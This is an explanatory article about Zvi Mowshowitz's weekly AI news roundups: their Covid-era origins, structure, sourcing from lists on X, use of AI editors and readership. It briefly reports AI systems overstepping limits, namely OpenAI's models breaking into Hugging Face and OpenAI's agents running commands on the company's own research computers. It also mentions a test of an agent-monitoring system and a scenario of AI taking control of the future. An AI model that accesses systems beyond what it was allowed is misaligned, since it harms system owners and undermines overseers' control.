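# Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI posts: exhaustive news gathering with fast commentary

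## Where the weekly AI posts came from and what one contains

Zvi Mowshowitz writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Since February 2023 he has published a numbered weekly post there that gathers the week's news about artificial intelligence and comments on it. Number 197 came out on 3 December 2026. The posts also appear on LessWrong, a forum about rational thinking and the risks of AI. Mowshowitz spent about ten years playing the card game Magic: The Gathering and writing about it for a living, then bet on sports, tried to build a personalised-medicine company called MetaMed, and traded at the firm Jane Street. When Patrick McKenzie asked him how to describe his work in *Bet on it*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, he settled on "public intellectual" or "rogue journalist about AI".

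Most of a weekly post is aggregation, which means collecting items from many sources, with links and excerpts. Mowshowitz adds commentary, which is his own judgement on an item soon after it appears. Aggregation and commentary differ from distillation, which rewrites existing research to make it easier to understand, and from original analysis, which adds a new argument, finding or model. (AI developers also use "distillation" to mean training one model on the outputs of another, as in "Massive Fraudulent Distillation", a recurring heading in recent issues.) Mowshowitz also publishes standalone posts on single subjects, which the weekly post often summarises and links to.

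### From Covid to AI

Mowshowitz wrote weekly posts about Covid before he wrote them about AI. He recalls starting in February 2020, because he was already following the outbreak closely and had a blog. The early pieces gave warnings and basic information, but they soon settled into a routine, which he described to McKenzie. He built a Twitter list solely to follow Covid. Each week he set out the numbers by region, compiled the news, and predicted the next week's numbers. A week later he compared his prediction with the result, noted whether it was too high or too low and in which region, and adjusted his model. He treated deaths separately because they lag behind cases.

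In *Covid 3/17/22* (2022), for instance, he estimated that the BA.2 variant was 25% more infectious than BA.1, and concluded that another wave was possible but expected that it would not need to be disruptive. Anyone could check such statements a few weeks later.

The scoring looked only one week ahead, however, and his biggest mistakes were about longer periods. Mowshowitz told McKenzie that he had expected the virus to explode and burn itself out within months, so his family took a month-to-month lease when they left New York City. He realized only in the summer of 2020 that the country would hold the epidemic at a terrible level without letting it explode, neither solving the problem nor going back to normal. He calls his vaccine coverage probably his biggest failure after that. In early 2021, doses sat unused while people searched for them. Mowshowitz wrote about distribution constantly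 but did not press the practical question of how a reader could get a shot. He traced the failure to a weakness in his method that is not specific to Covid. He reads carefully chosen feeds and responds to what they bring, which works less well when somebody needs to go out and do something.

By early 2023 the Covid posts had begun to cover other subjects. *Covid 2/16/23* (2023) discusses whether a video-maker who pays for strangers' eye operations is practising effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money. Around this time Mowshowitz joked on Twitter that weekly AI posts would replace the weekly Covid posts. He told the host Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz* that he had meant this as a picture of a nightmare, but everyone said yes please. He had followed the arguments about AI since the late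 2000s, when the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how abruptly machine intelligence might take off. But he had avoided the subject because he thought his mathematics was too weak for the research of that period and that other people were better placed to do it. Gathering the news called for other skills, which he had just spent three years practising on the Covid posts.

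He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had written more than 10,000 words a week ever since. One aim was to provide a "one-stop shop" where a person who otherwise ignored AI could look in once a week and click through on whatever mattered. He also wanted to develop a way of thinking about AI over many weeks, so that readers could reason for themselves instead of relying on his conclusions.

Mowshowitz's funding also dates from his Covid writing. He did most of that work unpaid, then asked whether anyone wanted to support it. A small group who asked to remain anonymous began paying him to write full time, and they were still doing so when he spoke to McKenzie. In the interview he doesn't say who they are or how much they pay, so readers can't compare their interests with what he writes about AI companies.

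The AI posts dropped one part of the Covid routine, the section that compared last week's predictions with what happened. AI has no weekly case count to predict, and none of the issues discussed below lists such a section in its table of contents.

### The rules of the first issue

*AI #1* dealt mainly with Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft had just built into its search engine Bing. Sydney had insulted and threatened users and declared its love to a New York Times reporter. The issue shows Mowshowitz's different kinds of writing side by side. He took ten examples of alarming replies from a compilation on LessWrong, shortened them and tried to make them more readable, which is aggregation with a little distillation. To address how Microsoft came to release such a product, he quoted a long comment by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who argued that Sydney was a GPT-4 model developed in a hurry.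 Mowshowitz said Gwern was better suited to the question than he was, and added only short remarks on Microsoft's haste.

Further down he described a scenario of his own, in which an AI search engine gives friendlier results to people who have praised it online. Websites and then organisations start courting it, criticising it becomes risky, and people eventually lose control of the future to a system with no goals of its own. He thought this unlikely, but the scenario is a small example of original analysis rather than news.

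Mowshowitz listed his ground rules before any of that. The post would be accessible to people who did not know LessWrong and its concepts, and he encouraged readers to skip around. It would leave out most things that had not come to light in the past week, and most technical material, partly because he had not kept up with it. It would have a section for bad arguments about AI safety but no discussion of helpful proposals, no speculation about future paths to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and little on what a reader could do. He called himself an amateur and expected experts to correct him. He did not consult them first because of what he called "speed premium issues". A piece has extra value when it appears quickly, and waiting for experts' notes would have lost that value. He would sometimes state views without defending them, and he told anyone who wanted depth that he was not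 their best source.

The weekly schedule has held up better than any other part of the plan. The first issue appeared around 21 February 2023, days after the Covid post of the 16th. Issue #197 came out on 3 December 2026, a little over 197 weeks later. An unbroken weekly run would have taken 196. The missed week came before *AI #5*, which covers an open letter calling for a moratorium on training models more powerful than GPT-4 and mentions Yudkowsky's reply in Time magazine. Those references date the issue to about 30 March 2023, five weeks after the first instead of four. Mowshowitz published 192 more issues in the 192 weeks from then to #197, so by that count he has not missed a week since, even for holidays.

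### Inside an issue

*AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) opens with fourteen short paragraphs on what Mowshowitz considers the main events. The lead item is a pair of joint statements about recent advances in breaking cryptography, one from US government agencies and one from eight companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The agencies and companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz tells readers to upgrade and promises full coverage once the situation is clearer.

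He judges other items immediately. In the opening, he says only that the California AI Report "is excellent". For larger subjects, he gives a verdict and a bold link to a standalone post. For example, he writes that OpenAI's new model GPT-6.2 Astra has become more intelligent but less useful in many respects, so he still mostly uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. One bold link, on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, leads to a different post, apparently a mistake made in haste.

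A paper from the Center for AI Safety proposes engineering AI systems so that nobody has grounds to claim rights for them. Mowshowitz puts off his coverage to the following week, but he already calls the approach "extremely terrible and mistaken" and gives several reasons, including that it would damage alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Unusually, the commentary comes before the excerpts, so a reader who stops at the opening can't check his judgement against them.

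A numbered table of contents follows the opening, and nearly every heading in it has a teaser of a few words. *AI #192* (2026) lists 38 sections and *AI #193* (2026) lists 30, the same number as *AI #5* (2023). Many of the headings are jokes or allusions that recur from week to week, and new readers need them explained.

| Heading | What goes under it | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Language Models Offer Mundane Utility | Practical, everyday uses of AI | Cisco's plan for two people to rewrite nearly all its old code (#193) |
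| Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility | Failures, and people who do not use AI | A European logistics firm that blames German works councils (#193) |
| On Your Marks | Benchmarks and other tests of models | A safety evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek (#197) |
| Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon | Fake media and automated accounts | The lost battle over deepfakes (#193) |
| They Took Our Jobs | Effects on employment | Microsoft's buyout offer to 60,000 workers (#192) |
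| Show Me the Money | Investment and company finances | A $63 billion debt deal for Anthropic's chips (#192) |
| Quiet Speculations | Where AI may be heading | Why human performance is no ceiling (#197) |
| The Quest for Sane Regulations | Law and policy | The new Congress's worries about AI (#193) |
| The Lighter Side | Jokes, at the very end | One labelled only "Betrayal" (#193) |

The teasers do not always help. In *AI #5*, the teaser for "They Took Our Jobs" is a remark that perhaps you should have bought the insurance, which makes sense only after reading the section. In it, Mowshowitz reports Hanson's proposal to sell workers insurance that pays out if robots take most jobs. He finds the idea interesting but lists problems it would have with funding and definitions, and points out that a single payout would protect a person's finances but do nothing about wider social breakdown.

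Items vary widely in length. The prices of Claude's renamed subscription plans get one short paragraph in *AI #193*, without comment. *AI #192* reports that Matthew Zirwas, a doctor, has become more hopeful that AI will cure diseases soon, and Mowshowitz answers in a sentence that he does not see how this gets past the US Food and Drug Administration. A long section of *AI #5* covers the economist Bryan Caplan, who had bet that no AI would get As on five of his last six exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A three months later. Mowshowitz went through the exam, noticed that 20 of the 100 points were for summarizing well-known economists' positions, disputed Caplan's model answer to a question about credit markets, and wrote a full answer of his own. He asked Caplan in the comments what grade it would get, but Caplan did not reply.

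Four headings from the contents of *AI #5* remain in #197: those on mundane utility, jobs and deepfakes, and "In Other AI News". Mowshowitz explained in 2023 that news of capabilities came first, safety after it and jokes last. Recent issues roughly keep that order, with a much larger block on money, chips and regulation in between. In #5 he also told readers by number which sections were worth their time. Recent issues put a few headings in bold instead, apparently for the same purpose.

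The ground rules have lasted less well than the headings. Mowshowitz had dropped the exclusion of helpful proposals by *AI #5*, which has a "happily expanding" section for reasonable arguments about keeping AI from killing everyone. Technical material is now routine. *AI #192*, for example, has sections on OpenAI's new mathematical results and on a test of its system for monitoring AI agents. *AI #193* hardly fits the rule against speculating about the path to AGI, since two of its sections concern recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. A regular section called "Get Involved" now covers what readers can do. The limit to the past week mostly stands, though a backlog has stretched it. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz "finally" gets to the California report and an older OpenAI announcement.

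Openness to newcomers has probably declined the most. One of the first commenters on *AI #1* already doubted it, comparing Mowshowitz's Covid posts with those of the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, who traded detail for readability and, the commenter thought, changed some minds that way. The opening of *AI #197* uses the abbreviation ONCD (the US Office of the National Cyber Director) and the word "handoverism" without explaining either, and uses "crypto" for cryptography. A newcomer would have trouble with the first page, though a regular reader will not mind. As for being an amateur, Mowshowitz told McKenzie that he does this work "all day, all the time".

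### How a story moves: The Hackening

Mowshowitz uses standalone posts for material that doesn't fit in the weekly post, and he now publishes more of them than he used to. He told McKenzie that he tried to write one to three other posts in addition to the Thursday one. A later interview page, The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, puts his output at five or more long posts a week. A subject can move back and forth between the two formats, as happened in autumn 2026.

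*The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a standalone post of 23 October, takes its name from talk at a small conference the week before. Many people there expected AI to make the internet severely hostile within six to twelve months. Some worried that they would have to assume an attacker had full control of any phone connected to it. Days later the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, had to rush out a fix for two critical flaws that several groups had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The plan was to release the fix before announcing the problem, but the embargo broke more than six hours early. Amazon reported that attacks had begun by 17 October, four days before disclosure. The discussion site 4chan went read-only and the Internet Archive went offline for a time.

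Much of the post is aggregation, including a stranger's reply to someone who had asked for PHP to be explained as if to a five-year-old. Mowshowitz himself advises readers to get their security in order and make some basic preparations, because both take little effort, and not to panic. He also points out a fact that matters beyond this episode, which is that the bug was 14 years old and someone had noticed it in 2024, when nobody thought it significant.

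Six days later, Mowshowitz covered the story in his weekly post, #192. He linked the standalone piece from the opening and gave "The Hackening" a bold section; in its teaser he asked whether this now counted as a quiet week. He wrote that security testers and well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important break-ins so far, so there had been no major damage, but he did not expect that to last. A separate bold section, "Slack Off", covered what he called the scariest hack of the week, in which testers got into Anthropic's workplace chat system through flaws in other companies' software.

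*AI #193*, from 5 November, reports in its teaser that hackers took billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the heading is again in bold. The section just above it, "Cyber Lack of Security", has a plain heading and covers the ability of the model GLM 5.3 to compromise the Firefox browser. The two sections appear to separate what models can do to software from what attackers have actually done, although Mowshowitz does not say so explicitly and the PHP post had covered both.

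By #197 the heading was no longer in bold, and the teaser mentioned only the "low-key conventional part of the Hackening this week". Mowshowitz had put the unconventional part, the news about cryptography, at the top of the opening and planned to cover it separately, possibly over the weekend. The story had started as a standalone post and shrunk over six weeks to an ordinary entry in a list, and it was about to become the subject of another long piece.

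A subject can also start in the weekly posts and grow into a post of its own. "Handoverism" is Mowshowitz's word for planning to let AI systems take charge of the future. It came up in #195, and #197 covered it in two paragraphs of the opening and a section called "The Plan Is No Plan", which the teaser describes as a preview of tomorrow. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published the next day, repeats the section's title in its introduction and has its own table of contents.

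## How Mowshowitz finds, selects and writes the material

Mowshowitz has described his weekly routine only in pieces. He began *On Writing #3* (2026), a collection of other writers' advice with his replies, by saying that it was not the post about his core process, which he would write at some point. He gave the most detail in an interview that Nathan Labenz recorded for The Cognitive Revolution on 4 August 2026. The transcript is machine-generated and contains errors, such as "Saul" for OpenAI's model Sol, so the exact wording of some passages is uncertain.

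### Reading X through other people

Mowshowitz reads mainly on X (formerly Twitter). In the August interview he said he closely follows roughly 500 accounts. He reads them through lists, which show posts only from accounts the user has picked, much as he did for Covid. If one of them reposts or mentions something from outside the list, he follows it up, and he occasionally runs a search or explores a topic at length. He almost never uses the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm fills. He likes posts to encourage people and to steer that algorithm, so his likes are a poor record of what he uses. He includes many posts in his roundups without liking them, because he thinks they matter but doesn't like what they say.

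Because of the list, he also reads people he would rather avoid. His example was David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI. Mowshowitz finds Sacks's posts obnoxious and disingenuous, and never wants to read them in the moment. But his list includes people who don't share his views, and if they bring up something Sacks has written, he has to work out whether it is news. A post with a million views will also reach him, because somebody on the list will have reacted to it. If nobody brings a post up, he may ignore it, which he called a blessing. (The transcript is garbled here, but the rest of the answer makes the meaning clear.) He said the rule helps keep him honest, but that depends on how varied the list is, and he chooses the dissenters on it himself.

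When a company releases a model, he also asks people on X what they think of it, which works only if they have something to say. In *Zvi's Mic Works! Recursive Self-Improvement, Live Player Analysis, Anthropic vs DoW*, an early 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled struggling to get replies about OpenAI's GPT-5.4. He thought it might be the best model in the world, but he had too little data to tell whether to prefer it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People were tired of new releases every few weeks, and almost nobody had paid attention to this one.

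Mowshowitz learns much more from texts than from conversations. The writer Jasmine Sun has said that a newcomer to a topic will sound stupid for the first ten conversations about it, maybe fifty. He replied that fifty seemed like a lifetime and that he wasn't sure he had ever done even two. He finds it strange to impose on people for interviews, "especially when Claude is right there", though he added that he should go to the sources more often.

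### Choosing what to look into

Mowshowitz can't examine everything the list brings in, so he often uses other people's reactions to decide how much attention to give an item. In the early 2026 interview, Labenz asked him about the "fly upload", a project to run a copy of a fruit fly's brain on a computer. Mowshowitz had seen the news but hadn't looked into it. People seemed to find it cool but not momentous, and he was overwhelmed at the time, so he waited to see whether they would keep talking about it. They didn't, and he admitted that this might have been a mistake.

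The posts also contain similar judgements taken from other people. In *AI #176 Part 1*, from July 2026, Mowshowitz says he hasn't tried OpenAI's upgraded voice mode but passes on early reports that it is a step change, so readers at least know where the verdict comes from.

He leaves some subjects out for other reasons. In *On Writing #2*, published on 17 November 2025, he reviewed the economist Tyler Cowen's reasons for not covering a topic, such as having nothing to add or expecting to become stupider by writing about it. Most of them applied to him too. He added that he avoids statements that would make enemies or give people grounds to dismiss him, because that would make it harder for him to discuss other topics productively. He leaves other subjects as "someone else's department" because he has no time to look into them. He would like to write more about games, but such posts drive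 readers away permanently. Confidential information rarely stops him from covering something, since he can avoid revealing it without saying anything false. Readers cannot tell which subjects are missing for any of these reasons.

Mowshowitz covers the items he includes at length. He suggested in the same post that a writer should either cut a piece as far as possible or, when going long, put in everything that might be worth having. He finds cutting harder, and a piece of 500 to 800 words "takes forever" because he struggles over every word. He accepts that many readers will skip some passages in a long post. To help them choose, he uses bold headings, which his description of the blog confirms mark what he considers most unusually important.

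### Writing in order to think

Mowshowitz writes the text himself, and told The Cognitive Revolution in August 2026 that he would do so even if a model could produce it, because "the writing is how you think". In *On Writing #3*, he explained that he often starts before he knows what he wants to say and works it out on the page. He never writes a weak passage just to have a first draft. If a paragraph isn't good enough, he takes it as a sign that he hasn't finished thinking, and keeps working on it. When he realises that something is bad, he tends to start over, because he finds revising bad writing much harder than producing good writing. He thinks avoiding throwaway drafts is part of why he is fast, because he would have to rewrite them.

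Mowshowitz worries less about the weekly posts than about his ambitious standalone ones, in which he tries to set out a clear, lasting thesis. He compares writing roundups and weeklies to "clocking in". Their many short items also suit his temperament. In *On Writing #2* he says he deals with interruptions and changes of subject all the time, and almost requires them when a task is difficult. He writes with three 30-inch monitors, all in full use, and estimates that he is at least 50% less productive without them. By August 2026 he had a strict rule against writing anything longer than a tweet or a very short email on a laptop.

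Much of the work on a weekly post is mechanical, and Mowshowitz has automated as much of it as he can. He had an AI model write a Chrome extension that builds the table of contents, fills in many of the links, tidies the capitalisation in quotations and copies the post to a second site. In early 2026 he estimated that these jobs would otherwise take him about an hour a day, and he valued the unbroken concentration as much as the time saved. He also has a customised chatbot, Zvi Archivist, that searches his old posts so he can check whether he has already covered something.

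### From almost no AI to an AI editor

Mowshowitz did not mention AI tools when he described his working day in 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents* in February 2024. In *On Writing #2*, from November 2025, he said he used AI for "almost none" of the writing itself. He found that the models had terrible taste, made awful suggestions with great confidence, and kept pushing his prose towards the generic. They were usually right about spelling and grammar mistakes, and their lists of possible factual errors were worth going through. He thought he should always ask for such a list, but he evidently didn't. He tried it on that post with two models and was not sure that the improvement justified the time.

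A few months later he was relying on AI to find things out. He told The Cognitive Revolution in early 2026 that he could ask GPT-5.4 what had happened in the last two days of Anthropic's court case and get a fairly complete answer with links. He had previously needed to check such answers almost automatically, but now he sometimes skipped the check when a mistake would do little harm, especially if GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 agreed. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because both may have found the same web page.

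By August 2026 he was also having AI check his finished posts. He gives the draft to Anthropic's Claude Fable, or sometimes to Claude Opus, depending on how much the post deals with cybersecurity. He asks for typos, conceptual errors, facts to verify, gaps, weak points and any disagreements. One reader told him it was weird to read his posts without typos. Earlier mistakes included a monthly roundup labeled "April 2025" on the front page of *Don't Worry About the Vase* in late April 2026, above a summary that began "AI continue to accelerate". The check does not catch every error, as the wrong link in the opening of *AI #197* suggests.

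He also tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a second editor, but it failed what he calls "editor bench". Sol would flag an error with 99% confidence and be wrong at least half the time, and it would prescribe how to phrase a statement and label the problem a blocker for publication. Adjusting its instructions improved the results somewhat, but not enough to justify sorting through a second list when he was ready to publish. If half of the most confident warnings are false, their stated confidence doesn't help him decide which to check first. This was one writer's impression of one model under his own instructions, and he published no tally.

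Labenz had a different problem with his AI editor, Fable. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Labenz coined the word "OpenFace" for the incident, but Fable responded that no such thing existed. He was therefore building a tool to give the model background on current events from posts he had liked on X. Mowshowitz called the idea "potentially genius" but argued against taking it too far.

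He wants his AI editor to be confused by whatever will confuse his readers. A model can piece together scattered information better than most people, so if it can't work out a reference, the average reader probably can't either. He sometimes leaves such a reference in as a bonus for longtime readers, but he rewrites the passage if his point depends on it. If the editor had read everything he reads, it would understand every allusion, and he would fall for the "illusion of transparency", the mistaken belief that one's meaning is obvious to others. He also wants the model to form its own opinion, which it can hardly do if he has chosen all its evidence.

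This independence brings some tedium, as when he has to tell Fable for the fifth time that xAI has merged with SpaceX. A larger drawback, which he didn't mention, is that a model without information about the latest events is least able to check claims about them, and those claims are the main content of a weekly post. Warnings about obscure references also help only if he acts on them. Either the editor didn't flag the unexplained terms at the top of *AI #197* or Mowshowitz decided to keep them.

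### Half an hour against the news

Mowshowitz told Labenz that an AI check takes about half an hour, half of it spent waiting for the models and half making the changes. In 2023 he had given speed as his reason for not consulting experts before publishing. The AI check causes a much shorter delay, and he usually accepts it. But in the week before the August interview he published one post unchecked because getting it out quickly mattered too much, and he was very happy with that decision afterwards. He explained that when news moves quickly, events during the half hour may force him to edit again, and if he keeps repeating the cycle the post may never come out. He didn't name the post, so nobody can compare its errors with those in the posts he checked.

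By his own estimates, the tools still save him time overall, because they save an hour a day on formatting and add half an hour to each of about five posts a week. But he doesn't feel he has more free time. He spends some of the saved time on things he would not have done before, such as generating a banner picture when none of the images in a post will do. He also misses the idle time that slower work gave him to think.

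His hours are harder to compare over time. In February 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that he had no fixed schedule and that his hours depended on the news, the backlog and how interesting the day was. He was more likely than not to be working on something related to AI between about 8:00 and 6:00, for six or seven hours on average. He tried to keep Saturdays free and spent much of Sunday with his family. In August 2026 he gave no new total but described firmer limits. He stays off email and social media for 24 or 25 hours from about five o'clock on Friday, and he doesn't work over lunch. He had broken the Friday rule a few times in recent months for speed, and then tried to take a different day off. Posts on other subjects were piling up until AI news slowed down.

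### What a list on X can miss

Someone who follows AI mainly through X will learn late, or never, about things that people discuss elsewhere. In *A lot is happening. How do you keep on top of things?*, a reader who also keeps up with the field lists private Slack and Signal groups and forums among the most useful daily sources. The list also includes several podcasts each week and Mowshowitz's newsletter. Someone relying on X will probably also miss researchers who don't post and documents in other languages. X can also distort the picture of what people think. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Mowshowitz said of a noisy faction opposed to AI safety that people mistake Twitter for real life when they shouldn't.

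Mowshowitz also uses other sources. His post on the Hackening drew on talk at a conference, and he sometimes has inside information. Speaking about the risk of missing things in the August 2026 interview, he said the most important items get reposted and highlighted, so he will mostly see them, though he conceded that he sometimes doesn't. He thought an AI search for what he had missed would mostly return things he had already read.

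This is convincing for a big hack or a new model, because 500 people who follow AI are unlikely to overlook either. It is much less convincing for something whose importance nobody has recognised yet, as was the case with the PHP flaw behind the Hackening until autumn 2026. Labenz, who reads other things, also found a gap during the August conversation. He asked about the 22-point AI platform of Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate in that day's Senate primary in Michigan. Mowshowitz hadn't looked into it, said he could monitor only some situations, and commented based on what Labenz told him.

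Mowshowitz can't tell us how often this happens, because he can't count items that never reached him. He also judges importance partly by the reactions of the people he follows, so he won't see an item they ignore as a serious omission. His figures are estimates made in conversation, where he says he is less careful than in writing. Somebody else could test the method by compiling a list of AI developments without using X, for example from journals, court records and government notices, and checking how many appeared in his public weekly posts, and how late.

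## Who reads the posts and how they use them

Mowshowitz decides what to cover partly by watching how people react. Outsiders can learn about his readers mostly from public reactions too, such as recommendations, comments and likes. The people who react don't represent all his readers, since someone who gives up halfway through a very long post rarely writes in to explain why.

### How many readers there are

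Mowshowitz gives no subscriber number on the page where he describes his blog. The YesPress profile *Zvi Mowshowitz* puts it at more than 33,000, but the profile names no source and reads as if a machine wrote it, so the figure is at best a starting point for further checking. The newsletter directory Reletter listed the blog at 95th and 99th on two of Substack's charts in mid-2026 but gave no subscriber count. Those ranks compare the blog with others on the same charts and are only weak evidence of its audience size.

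Even a reliable subscriber count would not show how many people read the posts. Mowshowitz publishes on Substack, WordPress and LessWrong, and there are audio versions, so people can follow him for years without subscribing. Some subscribers presumably leave many of the emails unopened. Paid subscriptions are no better a guide, because every post is free and paying unlocks nothing. Mowshowitz asks people not to pay unless they want to give him money and can afford it.

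The number of likes and comments on a Substack post depends heavily on when you count them. On the day they came out, Mowshowitz's *AI #194* (2026) had 25 likes and 12 comments, *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had 38 and 8, and #197 had 21 and 9. After six days, #193 had 122 likes and 53 comments. Other factors matter too, since #192 had only 77 likes and 30 comments after about two weeks. If the figure of 33,000 subscribers is roughly right, fewer than one subscriber in 250 had liked #193.

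The comments are more informative than the counts, but they probably make readers look more satisfied than they are. Under a weekly post from early 2026, a LessWrong reader suggested combining some of the material into a "new models this week" post. The reader had held back the suggestion for a long time because it felt like "complaining about free ice cream".

### Who recommends him

The strongest recommendation comes from an AI newsletter writer who spends several hours a day keeping up with the subject. In spring 2026 this writer posted a list of sources on LessWrong, with a top ten and 28 more for particular areas, and put Mowshowitz first. The writer said that if they could follow only one person, it would "unquestionably" be him, because his coverage is comprehensive and his judgement is consistently good.

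The writer is mainly interested in AI safety, the capabilities of models and where AI is heading, as is Mowshowitz. Someone who mostly wanted to know about Chinese industry or labour markets might choose differently. The writer also praises another newsletter, Transformer, for often including news that many of their other feeds lack, but doesn't say whether those feeds include Mowshowitz's.

On 28 September 2024, peterhartree asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum how they kept up with AI safety news, in a post titled *How do you follow AI (safety) news?* The post was prompted by the fact that people working on AI safety, including leaders in the field, had sometimes learned of important papers or organisations months or years later than they would have liked. Yonatan Cale replied that every new post by Mowshowitz covered everything, or almost everything, important that Cale had seen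 up to then.

Cale compared the posts with news from elsewhere, which is an informal test of their coverage and a better one than general praise. It can't reveal important items that Cale missed too. Cale also said the posts lacked a way to learn which AI coding tools were good.

peterhartree's own answer, the list of sources mentioned earlier, includes only one weekly newsletter besides Mowshowitz's, from the Center for AI Safety. Of the other four people who answered, one recommended Transformer and three linked to longer lists of sources. The thread was small (13 points for the question, four for Cale's answer) and is now more than two years old.

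peterhartree admitted to subscribing to far too many newsletters and not reliably reading the sources on the list, despite considering them fairly essential. A recommendation therefore shows that someone values the posts, but not necessarily that they read them.

The podcast The Cognitive Revolution also praised Mowshowitz, describing him in August 2026 as "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle". In an earlier episode, its host, Nathan Labenz, had said there was "arguably nobody better" for the show's mix of broad awareness and sharp insight. But the August episode was Mowshowitz's eleventh appearance, and a host has good reason to speak well of a guest he keeps inviting. The Jason Collins blog, an economics-minded newsletter, lists him among its recommended Substacks but gives no reason.

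There is less evidence that people in power read the posts. In his Thanksgiving message at the start of #196, Mowshowitz said he was grateful that many people listen to his views and advice "in both public and private", but he named none of them, perhaps because he promises sources confidentiality. A public statement by an official would be much better evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI #117* (2025) mentions one, but it concerns a different work. US Vice President JD Vance had talked about reading *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over a few years.

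### The cost of reading everything

The LessWrong writer who would choose Mowshowitz above everyone else also counted 11 posts by him in the first half of April 2026, with a total of about 97,000 words. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for an adult reading silently, they take about 6.7 hours to read, or 27 minutes a day over the 15 days. If he kept publishing at that rate, a full year of posts would take about 164 hours, or roughly four 40-hour working weeks.

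The count covers all his posts, not just the weekly ones, and one half-month may not be typical. The calculation also leaves out any time the reader spends following links, looking up terms or stopping to think. But much of the text is excerpts, and someone who already follows AI will recognise some of them and can skip those.

For a person whose job doesn't depend on AI, 27 minutes a day, or about three hours a week, is a serious commitment. The LessWrong writer spends several hours a day on AI news, but reads many other sources as well as all of Mowshowitz's posts. The writer joked about reading everything "because I'm insane" and advised others to skim for the most interesting parts.

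### Ways of reading less

In #194, Mowshowitz announced that he would speak at The Takeoff, a conference in Washington, about keeping up with AI on a limited time budget. The table of contents of *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published a week later, lists "My slides" under "The Week in Audio", presumably from that talk. His standing advice to blog readers is to read whatever parts they find most valuable.

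The quickest way to use a post is to read the opening and stop. In #197 the opening is about 800 words long and takes a little over three minutes to read. But it doesn't summarise the whole issue, and it can leave out things that Mowshowitz considers important. In #196, he put six of the 31 headings in bold, but the opening mentions only two of those subjects, Google's new model Gemini 4 Neon and the return of Jensen Huang as chief executive of Nvidia. Someone who stopped there wouldn't learn that joint guardrails were on the way, or that Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to keep its model Claude Opus 4.5 available. The opening of #195 also omits a bold section on the full extent of what happened on 19 July, when OpenAI's agents ran commands on the company's own research computers.

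Readers can catch most of these omissions by also reading the table of contents, which takes another minute or two, if the headings have teasers and bold type. Issue #194 was one of the harder ones to skim because its 35 headings had neither, and many were the usual jokes. Mowshowitz did put three short sections labelled "Briefly on" at the top for the week's main stories.

Because many headings return every week, regular readers can also go straight to the sections they care about. Someone interested mainly in employment can read "They Took Our Jobs" and skip the rest. But they may miss a qualification that comes later in the post. In early 2026, a LessWrong reader objected that people were reading too much into a measurement by METR, which tests how long a task AI models can complete, when METR's own staff had called the measurement noisy. The reader then edited the comment to add that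 Mowshowitz had said so himself further down.

Audio lets people follow the posts while cooking or commuting, but it takes longer than reading. The narrated version of #117 lasts 119 minutes. If the narration runs at about 150 words a minute, the post is nearly 18,000 words long and would take about 75 minutes to read silently. Skimming is also harder, because a listener can't glance down a page for the next bold heading. Cale linked to an audio version on Spotify, and peterhartree followed LessWrong mainly through a podcast feed of posts with at least 30 points from voters.

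Later, peterhartree built an app that gathered every link to an X post from a set of favourite newsletters into one feed, and then treated the X home page as off limits on weekdays. The set probably included Mowshowitz's newsletter, in which case the app showed the X posts he had selected without his commentary.

Mowshowitz says he often corrects posts after publication, so readers of the emailed copy may see errors that he has since fixed on the website. He also shortens quotations, changes their paragraph breaks and fixes obvious typos, usually without marking the changes. He tells readers to check the original source when in doubt and when it matters. Anyone quoting a person from one of his excerpts should always check the original.

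### A newcomer in late 2026

In the first issue, Mowshowitz wanted people who didn't know LessWrong to be able to understand his writing. The recommendations above are poor evidence of whether such readers still can, because Labenz, Cale, peterhartree and the LessWrong writer were already following AI when they praised him, so the text of the recent issues is a better guide.

A newcomer wouldn't understand some of what the posts say. In the opening of #193, Mowshowitz covers what he calls the big debate of the week in one sentence, made up mostly of the title of a standalone post, "Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused". He doesn't explain who Alexander is or what SURA stands for. The opening begins with Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, and he doesn't explain that term either. In #195, he gives the price of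 Gemini 4 Neon as "$3/$15", with no unit. Regular readers know this means $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output, where tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

Other passages need almost no background. In #194, he discusses forecasts that AI might transform the world in 2027. He thinks people should prepare both for a very disrupted year and for reaching 2029 with life mostly normal, and that a quiet 2027 wouldn't discredit everyone who had considered the danger possible. He compares them to Nate Silver, the election forecaster who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 when others were 99% sure Hillary Clinton would win. If Clinton had won, he thinks, Silver would have deserved to lose only a little credibility.

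A newcomer could probably pick up the main events and the practical advice from a late 2026 issue, but would get lost in the model comparisons and in debates that had been running for weeks. The recurring headings should become easier with practice, but every issue brings new names. Mowshowitz mentions five new AI models from three companies in the opening of #195 alone. Someone who reads once a month would have to start over each time, so the posts work better for regular readers than as the "one-stop shop" for occasional visits that he had in mind in 2023.

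### Grants and other signs of trust

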